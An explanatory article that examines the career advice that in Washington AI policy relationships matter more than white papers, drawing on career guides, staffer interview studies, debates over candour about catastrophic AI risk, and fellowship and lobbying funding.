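# "In Washington, relationships matter more than white papers": a piece of AI policy career advice

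## What the advice says and where AI policy guides give it

"In Washington, relationships matter more than white papers" summarizes career advice that people entering artificial intelligence (AI) policy in the United States often hear. The advice means that officials listen to people they know and trust, so a newcomer should spend time meeting people and maintaining a good reputation. People who give it often add that "DC is a small town". A white paper here is a report in which a think tank, company or advocacy group analyses a problem and recommends a policy. None of the career guides below contains this exact sentence, and most make a narrower claim.

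### The people and the papers

Congress writes federal law and sets the federal budget. People in Washington call Congress and everyone who works there "the Hill", after Capitol Hill. Its 100 senators and 435 representatives do little of the drafting. They employ staffers, who research issues, meet outside groups and write legislation. *Congressional staffing*, a review of the job by the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, cites the late senator Ted Kennedy's estimate that staff do 95 percent of the "nitty-gritty work" on bills.

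TechCongress' *Mastering the Congressional Meeting* (2018) compares a member's office to a small business, with the member as chief executive and the staffers as managers and employees. Other staffers work for committees, which every bill has to pass through, and often have more say over a bill's text than the member's staff. Outside programmes also place specialists in some offices as congressional fellows for a limited term, and usually pay them. TechCongress runs one such programme for technologists. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that helps people with technical knowledge get into government, runs another.

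Think tanks, advocacy groups and lobbyists all try to persuade all these officials from outside. Think tanks research policy and try to get their ideas adopted. Advocacy groups put less effort into working out what the policy should be and more into persuading officials or the public. Lobbyists are paid to persuade officials on behalf of a company, an industry or a cause. These roles overlap, and one person may hold several of them in a career.

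White papers come mostly from this outside group. According to Wellesley College's *Introduction to Think Tanks*, written for its students, policymakers and experts at other think tanks read think tank reports, and Congress may call on their writers to testify. So a white paper can both give officials a proposal to use and show that its author knows the subject.

### Four claims in one sentence

The advice runs together four claims that can be true or false separately:

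- Contacts get people jobs.
- Contacts get people access, which means a meeting with an official or staffer, or at least a reply.
- Trust gives people influence, which means that an official or an office does something differently because of them.
- A lost reputation is hard to regain.

Relationships can get someone a job or a meeting without giving them any influence over policy. Only the claim about influence really compares relationships with white papers, since white papers are meant to change policy. Yet much of the advice given under this heading is about getting hired.

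### Jobs

Washington career guides were telling people to network long before AI policy was a field. The Institute for Humane Studies, a libertarian organisation that supports students, had a general guide online by September 2011, *Creating Your Path to a Policy Career*. An extract from it by Ashford, in *The Art of Networking*, suggests that beginners can draw on co-workers, alumni groups, think tank events, mentors, friends and acquaintances. University careers pages give similar advice. The University of Virginia tells economics students that Hill offices leave many jobs unadvertised, and that most staffers will admit networking is "frequently the key" to getting one. Emory University's *GCA Guidance* makes the same point about jobs across Washington.

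The best-known AI version of this advice is probably in 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape*, published in November 2025 and updated since. In discussing how to choose an early job, the guide says that "policy is highly network-driven". It encourages readers to build career capital, meaning the skills, contacts, credentials and reputation that make later jobs and influence possible. An intern in Congress who spends much of the day answering phones may still gain more career capital than someone in an AI-focused role that offers fewer contacts and less knowledge of how policy works. "Who will I meet?" is the first question the guide suggests asking about a role. The others concern what one would learn, which skills one would develop and how strong a credential the role is. Networks are therefore one of several considerations, which also include writing and research.

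In December 2025, TechCongress published similar advice by Emmy Ly, a former security engineer who was then its communications intern. She writes that "policy careers are built on relationships", and that relationships open doors "just as much as" the content one studies. She also tells engineers that reading and writing "will define your career", and that waiting for the perfect moment to start writing is a trap.

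Horizon's newsletter, Launchpad, gives more practical detail in *How to make the most of your summer in DC* (Gordon, 2026). Gordon invents a joke unit, the "microhire", worth a one-in-a-million chance of eventually getting a job. He rates a one-to-one coffee with a well-chosen person at 8,000 microhires and a typical encounter at a big networking event at 600. The numbers are made up, as his editor admits, but he seriously advises interns to go to events mainly to set up coffees, start with the people in their own office, and ask each of them who else to talk to. He also devotes a good part of the guide to written work, calling policy memos "the closest thing to a universal currency in policy" and telling interns to put real effort into one or two pieces they can show an employer. He adds that a think tank will often expect a policy brief or blog post, while a Hill office will get more from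 a strong letter to a constituent than from a ten-page research paper.

The guides agree that contacts help a great deal in getting a job, and the AI guides don't treat contacts as a replacement for being able to write. None of them measures how much contacts help. They report what people in the field have seen, which is decent evidence about hiring, since many of those people were hired through contacts or have done the hiring.

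### Access

80,000 Hours make their bluntest remarks about access in an endnote, where they write that Congress "can be surprisingly insular". They add that members are hard to pin down without strong relationships, and that staffers are overextended and hard to reach. They see three ways around this: working on the Hill, having a well-tended network, or joining an advocacy group whose job is dealing with Congress.

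A relationship in this sense need not be personal. American University, in advice to scientists based on interviews with members of both parties and their staff, reports that policymakers trust people and organisations with a history of useful dealings with their office. Most policymakers also think well of universities, scientific societies and government laboratories. A newcomer employed by one of these institutions therefore starts with more credibility than one who isn't.

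Writing can also lead to contact with staffers. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission who now leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, said in a May 2026 Launchpad interview that staffers follow the public conversation about AI and sometimes invite in people whose work they have noticed. Credentials and experience still affect who gets in, though perhaps less than they used to. An expert may not know which committee to approach or what a good meeting with a staffer looks like, and can lose credibility earned in public by seeming not to take the staffer's job or time seriously.

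Getting a meeting does not guarantee a result. TechCongress complained in 2018 that interest groups, technologists and activists were citing the number of their congressional meetings as a measure of success, when "not all conversations have equal impact". In the writer's experience of working in Congress, many of the meetings were far less effective than they could have been.

### Influence

The line that people most often stretch into the slogan is "your reputation and relationships often matter more than your title", from the pages on Congress in the 80,000 Hours guide. The guide says "The 'Hill' runs on networks" and that success there depends on trust and on building coalitions with other offices, committees, lobbyists and advocates. The line compares reputation and relationships with rank and doesn't mention white papers. It is advice to someone weighing a job inside Congress, where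 a junior staffer whom colleagues trust may get more done than a senior one whom they don't.

Reports do come up later in the same guide, under think tanks. According to the guide, the most effective think tanks do more than publish "50-page reports" and wait for readers. They earn the trust of staffers and officials, and can then get research to the person who needs it when it is needed. In this account, someone still has to write the report, but it gets read because of that trust.

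Todd Moss goes further than anyone else here. He was a deputy assistant secretary of state and now runs the Energy for Growth Hub, a nonprofit that works on energy poverty, so his experience is in foreign and development policy, not AI. The Horizon Institute for Public Service interviewed him in *How to shape policy from outside government* (May 2026), the first post on Launchpad, which Horizon started because ideas about this kind of work "tend to travel through closed networks". Moss says that "trust is what matters most", calls networking "the channel for actually getting things accomplished", and warns that anyone who walks into a meeting without already knowing what the others think has lost. When he worked at a think tank, the standard product was a paper full of regression tables. He never saw a regression table in government, where he received summaries that were usually a page or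 less.

Even so, he says most of his policy work consists of one- and two-page memos, each written for a particular official and never published. He does not dismiss long reports either, since a very detailed one might be just what is needed to adjust the rules on nuclear safety. He cares about "who is using that report and toward what end".

His best example has both ingredients. Moss and a colleague, Ben Leo, helped create the blueprint for what became the US International Development Finance Corporation, a government agency that finances projects abroad. They took the idea to Bob Corker, then the Republican chair of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, who stood up in the first meeting and called it terrible. They came back with answers to his objections, and by the third conversation his staffer was suggesting improvements. It's hard to tell from this how much of their success came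 from trust and how much from a proposal good enough to survive Corker's objections. Moss also says the failure rate in this work is "huge", so an outsider with excellent relationships should still expect to fail most of the time.

There is less evidence for the claim about influence than for the claim about jobs. People can usually tell who got them hired, but it is much harder to know why an official changed course, and those who spend their days building relationships have some reason to credit the relationships. In its review of congressional staffing, 80,000 Hours acknowledges that there isn't much evidence on the role staffers play in legislation, and that it relied on interviews, journalism, biography and a small number of academic studies.

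### Reputation

The "small town" remark is also general Washington advice. In *Getting It Right*, a column for interns in the conservative outlet The Daily Signal, Hougham (2025) writes that "Washington is a small town" where people talk and news of an indiscretion can travel further than anyone would imagine. He means private conduct as much as work.

People in policy jobs worry about other things. Gordon worries that an intern on bad terms with the office will lack a strong reference, which employers often read as a red flag. Moss worries about discretion. He told the Horizon Institute for Public Service that someone who burns a relationship by being too public about it has lost that channel "permanently". That claim is narrower than the slogan's, because it covers one channel rather than all of Washington. In the same answer, he admits to "tons of mistakes", including revealing things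 he should probably have kept quiet, none of which has ended his career.

According to 80,000 Hours, people in Congress almost always pick a party and stay with it, and an early job or campaign donation can close doors on the other side years later. Even someone who does everything well can have a partisan reputation that the other party holds against them.

None of these guides offers evidence on how often people recover from a damaged reputation or how long it takes, so as a description of Washington, the warning rests on anecdote. It is still a reasonable precaution for someone with one internship and few allies.

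### A strong version and a weak one

The slogan has a strong and a weak reading. On the strong reading, a person who wants influence should build relationships and need not bother much with written analysis. On the weak reading, analysis can change policy, but usually only when someone officials trust brings it to the right person in a form that person can use.

80,000 Hours supports the weak version in almost those terms. So does TechCongress, since Ly asks engineers both to build relationships and to write, and to start writing early. Gordon is writing about jobs and takes no side on influence, though an intern who followed his advice would end the summer with memos as well as contacts. The older general guides are about finding work and don't address the question. Moss comes closest to supporting the strong version, but even he says that most of his policy work consists of short memos.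 He objects to long papers that have no particular reader.

A complaint in another Launchpad post fits poorly with the strong version of the advice. Kumar Garg of Renaissance Philanthropy recalls looking for ideas for the president's State of the Union address. He wished every think tank would send him a book of its year's work, with each proposal reduced to a sentence the president could say, followed by the reasoning, a link to the appendices and the phone numbers of experts to call. Instead he had to ask around to find out whether anyone had written on the subject.

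## The case for relationships: how trust and reputation work in Congress

Congressional staffers are often in Garg's position. They need an answer soon and don't know who has written about the subject, so they ask someone they know. The best case for the advice starts with this situation and depends only on staffers being busy, not lazy or corrupt.

### Why staffers rely on people they trust

Sheril Kirshenbaum was a fisheries biologist before she became a Senate staffer. In *"R&D" Means Something Different on Capitol Hill*, a 2025 essay for the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, she recalls that colleagues decided she was the office's "science person" and gave her everything from clean energy to toxic waste sites. Meetings ran back to back, with little time to think between them. Members have even less time. Suhay, Cloyd and colleagues calculate in *Recommended Practices for Science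 Communication with Policymakers* that a House member who spent 40 hours a week on 15-minute meetings with constituents would need over 80 years to see them all.

AI gets a small share of this time. Staff at the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that has since closed, guessed that a typical staffer with several issues to cover spends 20 to 30 minutes a year on it. They wanted more of staffers' time, which is a reason to treat the guess with caution, and they acknowledged that staffers in offices with a strong interest in AI may spend hours a week on it.

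One legislative assistant told Kirshenbaum that people came into the office with a crisis all day, that 95 percent of the time they weren't telling the truth, and that the job was to work out which 5 percent were. Few staffers have scientific training, and a claim about what an AI system can do might take a specialist weeks to check. So staffers check the person instead, by asking whether they have been right before or, if the two have never met, whether a colleague will vouch for them.

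Relying on trusted advisers is a sensible shortcut. Someone who has been right ten times is more likely to be right than a stranger, and advisers who want to be heard again have a reason to be honest. But the shortcut also favours whoever is around most, often lobbyists.

People who work in policy also change jobs often. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government*, they commonly move between government and outside contractors such as the research organisation RAND throughout their careers, sometimes because their party has lost power. Arshi Siddiqui started on the Hill answering phones and sorting mail, then advised Nancy Pelosi, who was Speaker of the House, and later became a partner and lobbyist at the law firm Akin Gump. People who were rude to her on the phone in that first job could have had to deal with her again in those senior roles. In *This Is DC's Unsung Skill,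 From the Capitol to K Street*, Siddiqui remembers small interactions that led to jobs or useful relationships.

Turnover also weakens networks. 80,000 Hours warns that people in government often have to rebuild relationships as colleagues and bosses leave. Some contacts move to more useful jobs, but many leave policy altogether.

### From a 50-page report to a bill

Suppose a think tank has written a 50-page report arguing that AI companies should have to tell the government about serious security breaches, and it wants a senator to introduce a bill. The steps that follow are typical.

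1. The author cuts the report to one page, covering the problem, what the senator could do and why it matters in her state. Her staffer won't check the argument, but he may look for signs that he can rely on it. These include citations, the names of the funders and, as Suhay and colleagues point out, a longer report behind the one-pager. So the 50 pages help even if nobody in the office opens them.
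2. A colleague at the think tank who used to work with the staffer asks him to take a meeting. Trust matters a great deal here, since he might never answer a stranger's email. She is lending the author her own reputation, and will find the next favour harder to ask if this meeting wastes his time.
3. At the meeting, the staffer asks who will oppose the bill and what companies in the state will think of it. He may know some of the answers already, so an evasive reply would cost the author more than an awkward one. One of Kirshenbaum's interviewees called a good lobbyist "worth their weight in gold" for saying straight what the lobbyist's side thinks and what deal it could accept.
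4. The staffer takes the idea to senior colleagues and to committee staff. Now his own judgment is on the line, and it helps if some of them already know the think tank.
5. The office asks for bill text. The think tank sends model legislation, meaning a draft bill that the office can rewrite. Trust probably matters most at this step, because one badly drawn definition could exempt half the industry and the staffer might not notice.

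Suhay and colleagues advise experts to share information while staff are still drafting a bill, because outsiders have much less effect once it has left committee. Contacts in congressional offices are one way to learn about a draft in time.

Some think tanks plan their work around this process. A think tank employee who spoke to people considering policy careers said that the organisation mostly used its reports as excuses to meet policymakers, and arranged the meetings through people who worked with them. This is one anonymous speaker's account of one employer, but it is about as close as anyone comes to saying that relationships matter more than white papers. Even there, the policymaker spends the meeting hearing what the report found, so someone still has to do the research.

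### What staffers and members told researchers

Two interview studies give this account some support. The first is Kirshenbaum's doctoral dissertation, *Exploring the Self-Perceived Role of Senior Legislative Staffers in Decision-Making* (2024). She interviewed 26 current and former senior staffers by video between March and September 2022 (she gives the number as 30 in a later essay). Fifteen had most recently worked in Democratic offices and eleven in Republican ones. She asked where they would look for information on climate change, genetically modified organisms and PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals.

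Trust and relationships came up in 25 of the 26 interviews. According to the essay, not one interviewee would call a scientist first.

Her ranking of sources complicates this apparent support for relationships. She ordered ten sources by how often and how favourably staffers mentioned them. Leaders of the staffer's own party came first, committee staff second and the internet third, ahead of constituents, colleagues in Congress and government bodies such as the Congressional Research Service. Industry lobbyists came seventh, followed by academic scientists, think tanks and, last, non-governmental organisations.

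Party leadership ranks first largely because staffers work for one side. Several described looking for evidence to support a position their party had already taken, and a trusted outsider will rarely change such a position. The internet ranks third, which suggests that writing does matter. Staffers with less than three years' service were the most likely to search online or use government resources, while the longest-serving relied on colleagues, committee staff and lobbyists. A clear report that turns up in a search might therefore reach a new staffer who has never heard of its author, though Kirshenbaum did not test this.

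Think tanks rank ninth, which puts white papers from organisations the staffer doesn't know at a disadvantage. Several interviewees suspected think tanks of serving their funders. Others often called on think tanks they trusted, so whether staffers take a think tank's paper seriously may depend on their relationship with it.

The second study is the American University research behind the advice to scientists described earlier. Suhay and colleagues interviewed 22 members of Congress and 20 staff from both parties, reviewed hundreds of scholarly works and surveyed over 600 scientists. They stress the value of past dealings with an office and of recommendations. They say a stranger recommended by someone close to a policymaker has a good chance of getting both time and trust.

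But congressional offices also trust institutions, such as the universities and government laboratories mentioned earlier. Working with an advocacy group that has a good record can help a scientist gain access to an office, or hurt if the office dislikes the group's politics. Local ties help too. In American University's *Social Aspects of Communication*, the web version of the advice, two members describe working to pass public health legislation after local doctors and scientists brought problems to their offices. The right employer or home district may partly make up for a newcomer's lack of a personal network.

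Relationships may matter most on new issues where the parties haven't yet taken sides. *Science communication poses barriers in Congress for evidence-based policymaking* (Akerlof, Lemos and colleagues, 2024) reports that congressional offices use science mostly to support established positions. *Helping Scientists and Engineers Work With Congress*, a reply by researchers to Kirshenbaum in Issues in Science and Technology, adds that staff have more trouble using science when their office hasn't yet decided, for instance because they lack time or don't know whom to contact. An expert the staffer already knows solves part of that problem.

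Both interview studies have the same weaknesses. Kirshenbaum recruited staffers through her own contacts and their contacts, and many told her they would not have agreed to take part in anyone else's study. The American University team also planned to reach staff through its networks, according to the National Academies' description of the project. This shows that contacts help people get access to Congress, but it also means the researchers mostly heard from people who respond to contacts. The interviewees were also describing their own habits, and a staffer may remember a friend's phone call but forget that the friend was passing on a paper. Statistical studies of lobbyists are better placed to show whether relationships change what Congress does.

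### How people lose trust

If staffers rely on trust instead of checking claims, misleading them is worse than making an honest mistake. A staffer can respond to a mistake by checking more carefully next time, but can no longer rely on the word of someone who has deceived them. Suhay and colleagues advise scientists to disclose conflicts of interest, admit when they don't know something and make clear when they are giving an opinion. People who warn about catastrophic risks from AI have particular reason to follow this advice, because they are bringing one more crisis, and an unusually large one, to staffers who disbelieve most of the crises they hear about.

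Breaking a confidence does similar damage. A staffer who shows an outsider an early draft risks trouble with the boss, and won't do it again if the draft turns up in the press. Moss's warning about permanently losing a channel was about this kind of indiscretion.

Abrasiveness matters because policy work depends on other people's cooperation. Siddiqui learned at the front desk that the right person could block even the most basic decision. Some offence is easy to avoid, and two members of Congress told the American University team that scientists who openly dismiss religion can lose religious people's trust. Siddiqui also warns that nobody in Washington can take second and third chances for granted, and recalls countless errors and missed opportunities with serious consequences. She doesn't describe them, so it's hard to tell whether they ended careers or only caused temporary setbacks.

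Careless posts can hurt their author's career long after they were written. *Considerations around career costs of political donations* (2025), a post on the online forum LessWrong, says the White House personnel office looks at public statements when it fills political jobs. The post suggests that the office cares less about old statements than about donations, and that it may never find obscure statements.

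### Party ties

Good conduct doesn't stop people from being identified with a party. Donations to candidates are public record, and the same post tells of someone who missed out on a fairly important political appointment because of a $25 donation to Hillary Clinton years earlier. There are only about 4,000 political appointees, compared with some 2.4 million civil servants, and the writer had heard no such story about the civil service. There was speculation that the Trump administration was checking donations for civil service jobs too, a practice the writer calls illegal. The writer estimates that having given Democrats more than $10,000 makes a civil service job about 20 percent harder to get.

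These figures are guesses. *Considerations around career costs of political donations* was written by a technical person who consulted about seven people in policy, and they often disagreed with one another. The general point is less doubtful, since 80,000 Hours gives a similar warning about donations.

Giving to both parties doesn't make a person neutral either. According to the post, making up for past donations takes a convincing change of heart, no earlier change of party, and about five times as much money for the new side, which few junior analysts could afford.

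### Whether people recover

Alexandra Toma, a former congressional adviser who ran a network of peace and security funders, gave a more forgiving rule in a 2015 talk to Georgetown students. *Top Ten Tips for a Successful Career in Washington, D.C. Policymaking* (Zelizer, 2020) summarises her first tip as being that Washington has no permanent friends and no permanent enemies. She too calls the city very small and warns against burning bridges, but she adds that in a city that size, an opponent on one project may be an ally on another. Her rule covers people who have fought over policy, not someone who lied to a staffer. She also tells students that they will have to choose a party in 90 percent of jobs.

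People can sometimes shed even a party label. In May 2025 President Trump withdrew Jared Isaacman's nomination to run NASA, saying he had discovered that Isaacman had donated to Democrats. Trump had also just fallen out with Elon Musk, and Isaacman had flown on Musk's SpaceX craft. Trump nominated him again in November. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *Isaacman Confirmed as 15th NASA Administrator*, a senator asked at the hearing whether Isaacman had given $2 million to Trump's super PAC in the meantime, and he replied that it should be no surprise he was a Republican. The Senate confirmed him 67 to 30, according to Roll Call's *Senate confirms Isaacman to be NASA administrator* (2025). Isaacman is a billionaire, so his case is weak evidence of what would happen to the person with the $25 donation.

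The AI company Anthropic fell out with the administration in early 2026 over a military contract, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk, but it recovered some of its standing within months. By September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was saying "We trust Anthropic", according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026). Tom Brown, one of the company's founders, had helped to repair the relationship in several conversations with Lutnick and another official. But Lutnick said he trusted the company because it had "done what we asked", so the talks don't fully explain the change. Anthropic was still fighting a second Pentagon designation in court.

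In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to lead its centre for testing AI models, then replaced him. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the administration pushed him out after four days because of his ties to Anthropic. The department told Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, only that it had decided to go in another direction. If the first account is right, Burns lost the job because of his former employer's dispute with the administration, before relations between the two improved.

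According to a former staff member of the Center for AI Policy, the reputation of groups linked to effective altruism has recovered in the press. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and it funds much work on AI risk. The staff member recalls that when the center started, the press treated such groups as naive or corrupt projects of self-interested billionaires, but later came to portray them as defenders of the public interest. The staff member gives the center and its allies some of the credit. Someone who reviewed the claim before publication suggested instead that journalists turned on the AI industry once they saw how much influence it had. Better press also doesn't necessarily get anyone hired. In October 2025, the LessWrong post on donations still rated a public link to effective altruism or AI safety as possibly a bigger obstacle to a government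 job than party affiliation.

None of this is systematic evidence. Neither interview study reports how often people regain an office's trust or how long it takes. The stories of recovery mostly involve people and companies with money or powerful friends, in part because an analyst whose emails staffers stopped answering wouldn't make the news. The cases show that "permanently" is too strong as a general rule, but not how likely a newcomer is to regain trust.

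## What critics add: written work, candour and unequal access

Newcomers to Washington have to earn trust, and several people in AI policy think good writing is one of the better ways to do it. Some harsher critics think Washington's reliance on contacts teaches people to keep quiet about what worries them most, and others think it rewards people who arrive with money or friends.

### Writing as a way to earn trust

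In answers to common career questions, written while he was a manager at OpenAI, Miles Brundage (2024) calls written output "in some sense the currency of AI policy and of AI policy careers". He was explaining what he looks for in job applicants, and says he mainly has research jobs in mind. No degree would assure him that someone would be useful, so he gives a lot of weight to interviews and writing. Gordon, who also compares policy memos to a currency, was writing about jobs too, so neither shows that a senator's office cares about anyone's papers.

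Still, a writer without contacts can produce good work. Brundage suggests using several formats, from tweets and blog posts to journal papers, because the informal ones take less time and bring feedback sooner. They also make it easier to publish at the right moment. He finds many AI policy papers unhelpful because they come too early, when they are too abstract to act on, or too late to affect the decision. Even a month's delay may make a paper less useful. But people inside government and companies have a better idea of when a decision is coming, so a writer who knows them also has an advantage in timing.

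Research sometimes changes what people in Washington believe. One example comes from the same series of career talks as the remark about reports being excuses for meetings. A common talking point was that China was far outspending the United States on AI. A think tank doubted this, researched it and produced a better estimate, and the talking point disappeared. The story doesn't include names or dates, so it's hard to know how much the estimate contributed. Contacts may well have helped it reach the right people, but producing it took research.

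*Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a LessWrong dialogue between Orpheus and hath, gives a much fuller account of what staffers want from an outsider. In May and June 2023, Orpheus, who had almost no policy experience and was working on a project at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, held 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staffers about the risks of AI. Orpheus got the meetings largely by sending a short mass email to staffers who handled technology, so access doesn't always take an introduction. Orpheus doubts this would have worked for another subject, though. AI had suddenly become important, few people in Congress knew much about it, and many staffers were grateful to have someone answer basic questions.

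Many of them asked whether Orpheus had draft legislation for the licensing scheme under discussion. Orpheus had only an unfinished paper of more than 20 pages for the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which had asked for comments on AI. In hindsight, Orpheus would have brought a short draft bill, a much shorter paper and business cards, and would have used its printed one-page summary from the first day instead of starting halfway through.

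So staffers do ask strangers for written work, as long as they can use it. Thomas and Clein of Leadership Connect, which has interviewed 74 congressional staffers since 2023, report that several congressional fellows found it harder to make their subject useful to a busy member than to understand it. One of them, Anita Rao, built a "5G Academy" to explain mobile networks to lawmakers who had almost no time.

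Orpheus's own assessment partly supports both sides. Orpheus thinks most of the trip's impact probably came from finding out which staffers were allies and starting to get to know them. Only about four cared a lot about extinction risk and were well placed to help with legislation. But before the trip, Orpheus had helped draft the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence public statement about extinction risk, and rates that as more than 100 times as impactful as many other projects. The statement's impact presumably owed a good deal to the people who signed it, so it is only partial evidence for the value of writing.

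### When protecting relationships keeps people quiet

Anyone who depends on an official's goodwill has a reason not to say things the official might find strange. People who went into policy because they think AI could kill everyone may therefore avoid mentioning that concern.

The head of CeSIA, a French AI safety think tank, complains about this in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, posted on LessWrong in mid-2026. Around ten civil society organisations had prepared a joint submission to an international consultation and invited CeSIA to sign. Most had already signed a public call for "red lines" on AI, and CeSIA's head says they took catastrophic risk seriously in private. Yet the submission named no specific risk, not even cyberattacks. The drafters wanted it to gain them access to officials, and worried that officials who disagreed about one risk would dismiss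 the whole submission. After two weeks of discussion, CeSIA declined to sign and sent its own submission naming the risks.

CeSIA's head calls the drafters "thoughtful people making a defensible bet about a specific audience" and admits to having done much the same. CeSIA removed the page about risks from its website, which made the organisation look a bit more institutional, and its head now regrets that decision.

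The think tank also searched 1,534 written submissions to the UN Global Dialogue on AI. The word "cyber" appeared in 518 of them, "superintelligence" in 15 and "takeover" in one. After a reader looked more closely, CeSIA's head added that about 7 percent raised loss of control in some form, but fewer than 1 percent wrote about human extinction or anything comparable. These counts are weak evidence of self-censorship, since most of the organisations may not share the worry. The joint letter is better evidence, but it is only one letter, and the writer knows European and international institutions better than Washington.

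Orpheus ran into something similar in Washington. The culture among people working on AI policy there was surprisingly discouraging of directness, and one fairly prominent person in the field had asked Orpheus not to meet staffers at all. In the meetings, Orpheus usually listed loss of control among several other dangers. Staffers were less sceptical than expected, and Orpheus would now emphasise the risk more.

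Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued for plain speaking in MIRI's 2025 piece *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He thinks listeners can tell when speakers are ashamed of their view, and so take it less seriously. If people talk about a milder danger than the one that motivates them, officials learn little about the real problem and may become suspicious. At one dinner, he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest remark anyone made was that future AI might help Iran to make nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe out humanity, and that this could start in as little as three years.

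Soares uses "courage" to mean naming the problem, and he doesn't object to doing it politely. In a footnote, he imagines telling a senator that they don't have to agree and can work together where their interests overlap. This approach is much easier to combine with a working relationship than his title suggests.

Soares's main evidence for candour is the response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. They asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements, and five gave strong praise. Most elected officials declined to comment, although some praised the book privately. Few famous strangers, such as Barack Obama and Oprah Winfrey, replied to their emails. They did much better with people to whom they had even a very thin personal connection, such as a friend who had grown up with an economist's son. The response to the book is therefore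 also decent evidence that contacts matter.

Soares and a friend also disagree about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Soares had advised the drafters to say outright that AI threatened human extinction. The friend, who had helped write the bill, concluded from the veto that the bill had already been slightly too controversial. Soares concluded that the cautious wording had failed, because national politicians such as Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance were still talking about AI regulation as a burden on an ordinary young industry. He admits that he and his friend each took the outcome as support for what they already believed.

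In the LessWrong comments on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, the user Buck objected that a stricter bill would have been easier to attack, and asked who would have switched to supporting it. Soares replied that, as he remembered it, he had thought his stricter version less likely to pass but better for the wider debate, though he said this might be hindsight. They partly disagree about what a bill is for, and Buck's view is probably more useful to a newcomer who wants a law passed this session. Buck also thinks officials have become more receptive almost entirely because AI has become more capable, while Soares gives some of the credit to people who spoke bluntly to them.

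More recent events give Soares some support. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, sources told Semafor in September 2026 that Cruz was working on a bipartisan AI safety bill with fellow senators Amy Klobuchar and John Thune. They said the main motivation was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that the race to build self-improving AI could end in human extinction. The sources were anonymous, and serious cyber incidents had alarmed Congress around the same time. Coxon had also worked at a leading AI company, which gave senators a reason to listen to him that most newcomers don't give them.

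The usual reply is that bluntness in a first meeting can lose an achievable win, because a staffer who would have helped with a modest reporting rule may decide the visitor is a crank. Orpheus agrees that some people in Washington would lose influence if they were completely direct. CeSIA's head partly agrees, and thinks it can make sense to hold back when a recommendation doesn't depend on understanding catastrophic risk. The same essay accepts that international institutions exclude pure advocacy groups from some meetings, and suggests that some organisations should work on the inside while others speak out.

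But holding back can also damage trust later. Soares worries about the adviser who talks only about biological weapons one year and says the next that everyone is on course to die. CeSIA's head adds that when officials adopt a recommendation without knowing the reason for it, nobody will defend it once it becomes inconvenient. It seems reasonable to start a first meeting with the modest request, as long as the visitor gives a straight answer when the staffer asks what the real worry is.

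Newcomers may also overestimate how much others talk about them. Brundage used to fear that people would discuss his failures behind his back, but now thinks they are mostly busy with their own work. He meant failures like rejected papers and missed deadlines, which are easier to forgive than a broken confidence.

### Who starts with contacts

If the advice is right about how much relationships matter, people who already have them start with a large advantage. Most of the staffers whom Thomas and Clein studied started in Congress as interns, and the internship led to either a job offer or a supervisor who could refer them elsewhere. Many internships now pay, but moving to Washington still costs money. Nicolas Landriel applied for more than 100 positions and lived on his savings for a month before he became a staff assistant. All 74 interviewees found jobs in Congress, so the study doesn't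 show how many people ran out of money before they could find one.

Thomas and Clein conclude that "The Hill runs on relationships more than on process". They mean this as advice, but it could just as well be a complaint, because they also say no formal system matches people to jobs or gets a good idea to the right committee staffer.

Fellowships help with the money. In late 2023, Horizon was paying most fellows a base salary of $105,000 and junior fellows $70,000, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). A fellow placed in Congress also starts with colleagues there, even if they knew no one there before.

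Critics also object to who pays the fellows who work on AI policy. In October 2023, Politico reported on fellows whose salaries came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation linked to effective altruism that was also Horizon's first funder. More than a dozen were working on AI in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, according to a summary in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, a Fortune newsletter (Lazzaro, 2023). The three senators closest to Majority Leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation each had a fellow, and one in Richard Blumenthal's office had come directly from OpenAI. Critics feared that the network would lead Congress to focus on long-term risks instead of rules that would bind tech companies sooner.

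Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, sees a plain conflict of interest. He told the Washington Examiner, in *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, that the AI industry was inserting staffers into Congress who might write the rules for it. The industry label doesn't fit very well, since the same article links the fellows to export controls on advanced chips, which reduce chipmakers' sales. His broader point, that funders shouldn't pay for staff who work on policies the funders care about, holds regardless of which policies they favor.

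Horizon told the Washington Examiner that it takes no policy positions, that its fellows and donors span the ideological spectrum, and that the host office decides what each fellow works on. It had placed nine fellows with Republican offices in Congress and six with Democratic ones. Remco Zwetsloot, its director, had earlier told the Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon turns down donors who seem to want specific policy outcomes. These are sensible rules, and some fellows have published criticism of apocalyptic arguments about AI. But a funder can have an effect without instructing fellows. Paying for AI specialists puts someone who thinks AI is important in more offices, and many fellows stay in government afterwards.

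Companies can pay for far more contacts than any fellowship programme. Anthropic and OpenAI spent a combined $6 million on lobbying in 2025, while Google spent $16.5 million and Meta $26 million, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*. The two AI companies spent almost as much in the first half of 2026. *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, digi.no's Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report, says Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million and OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million. Meta spent another $5.9 million in the third quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). Much of this money pays people to know staffers and keep in touch with them. A rising budget can also mean a company is worried, and POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) notes that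 the third-quarter jump came as the industry faced criticism from both parties.

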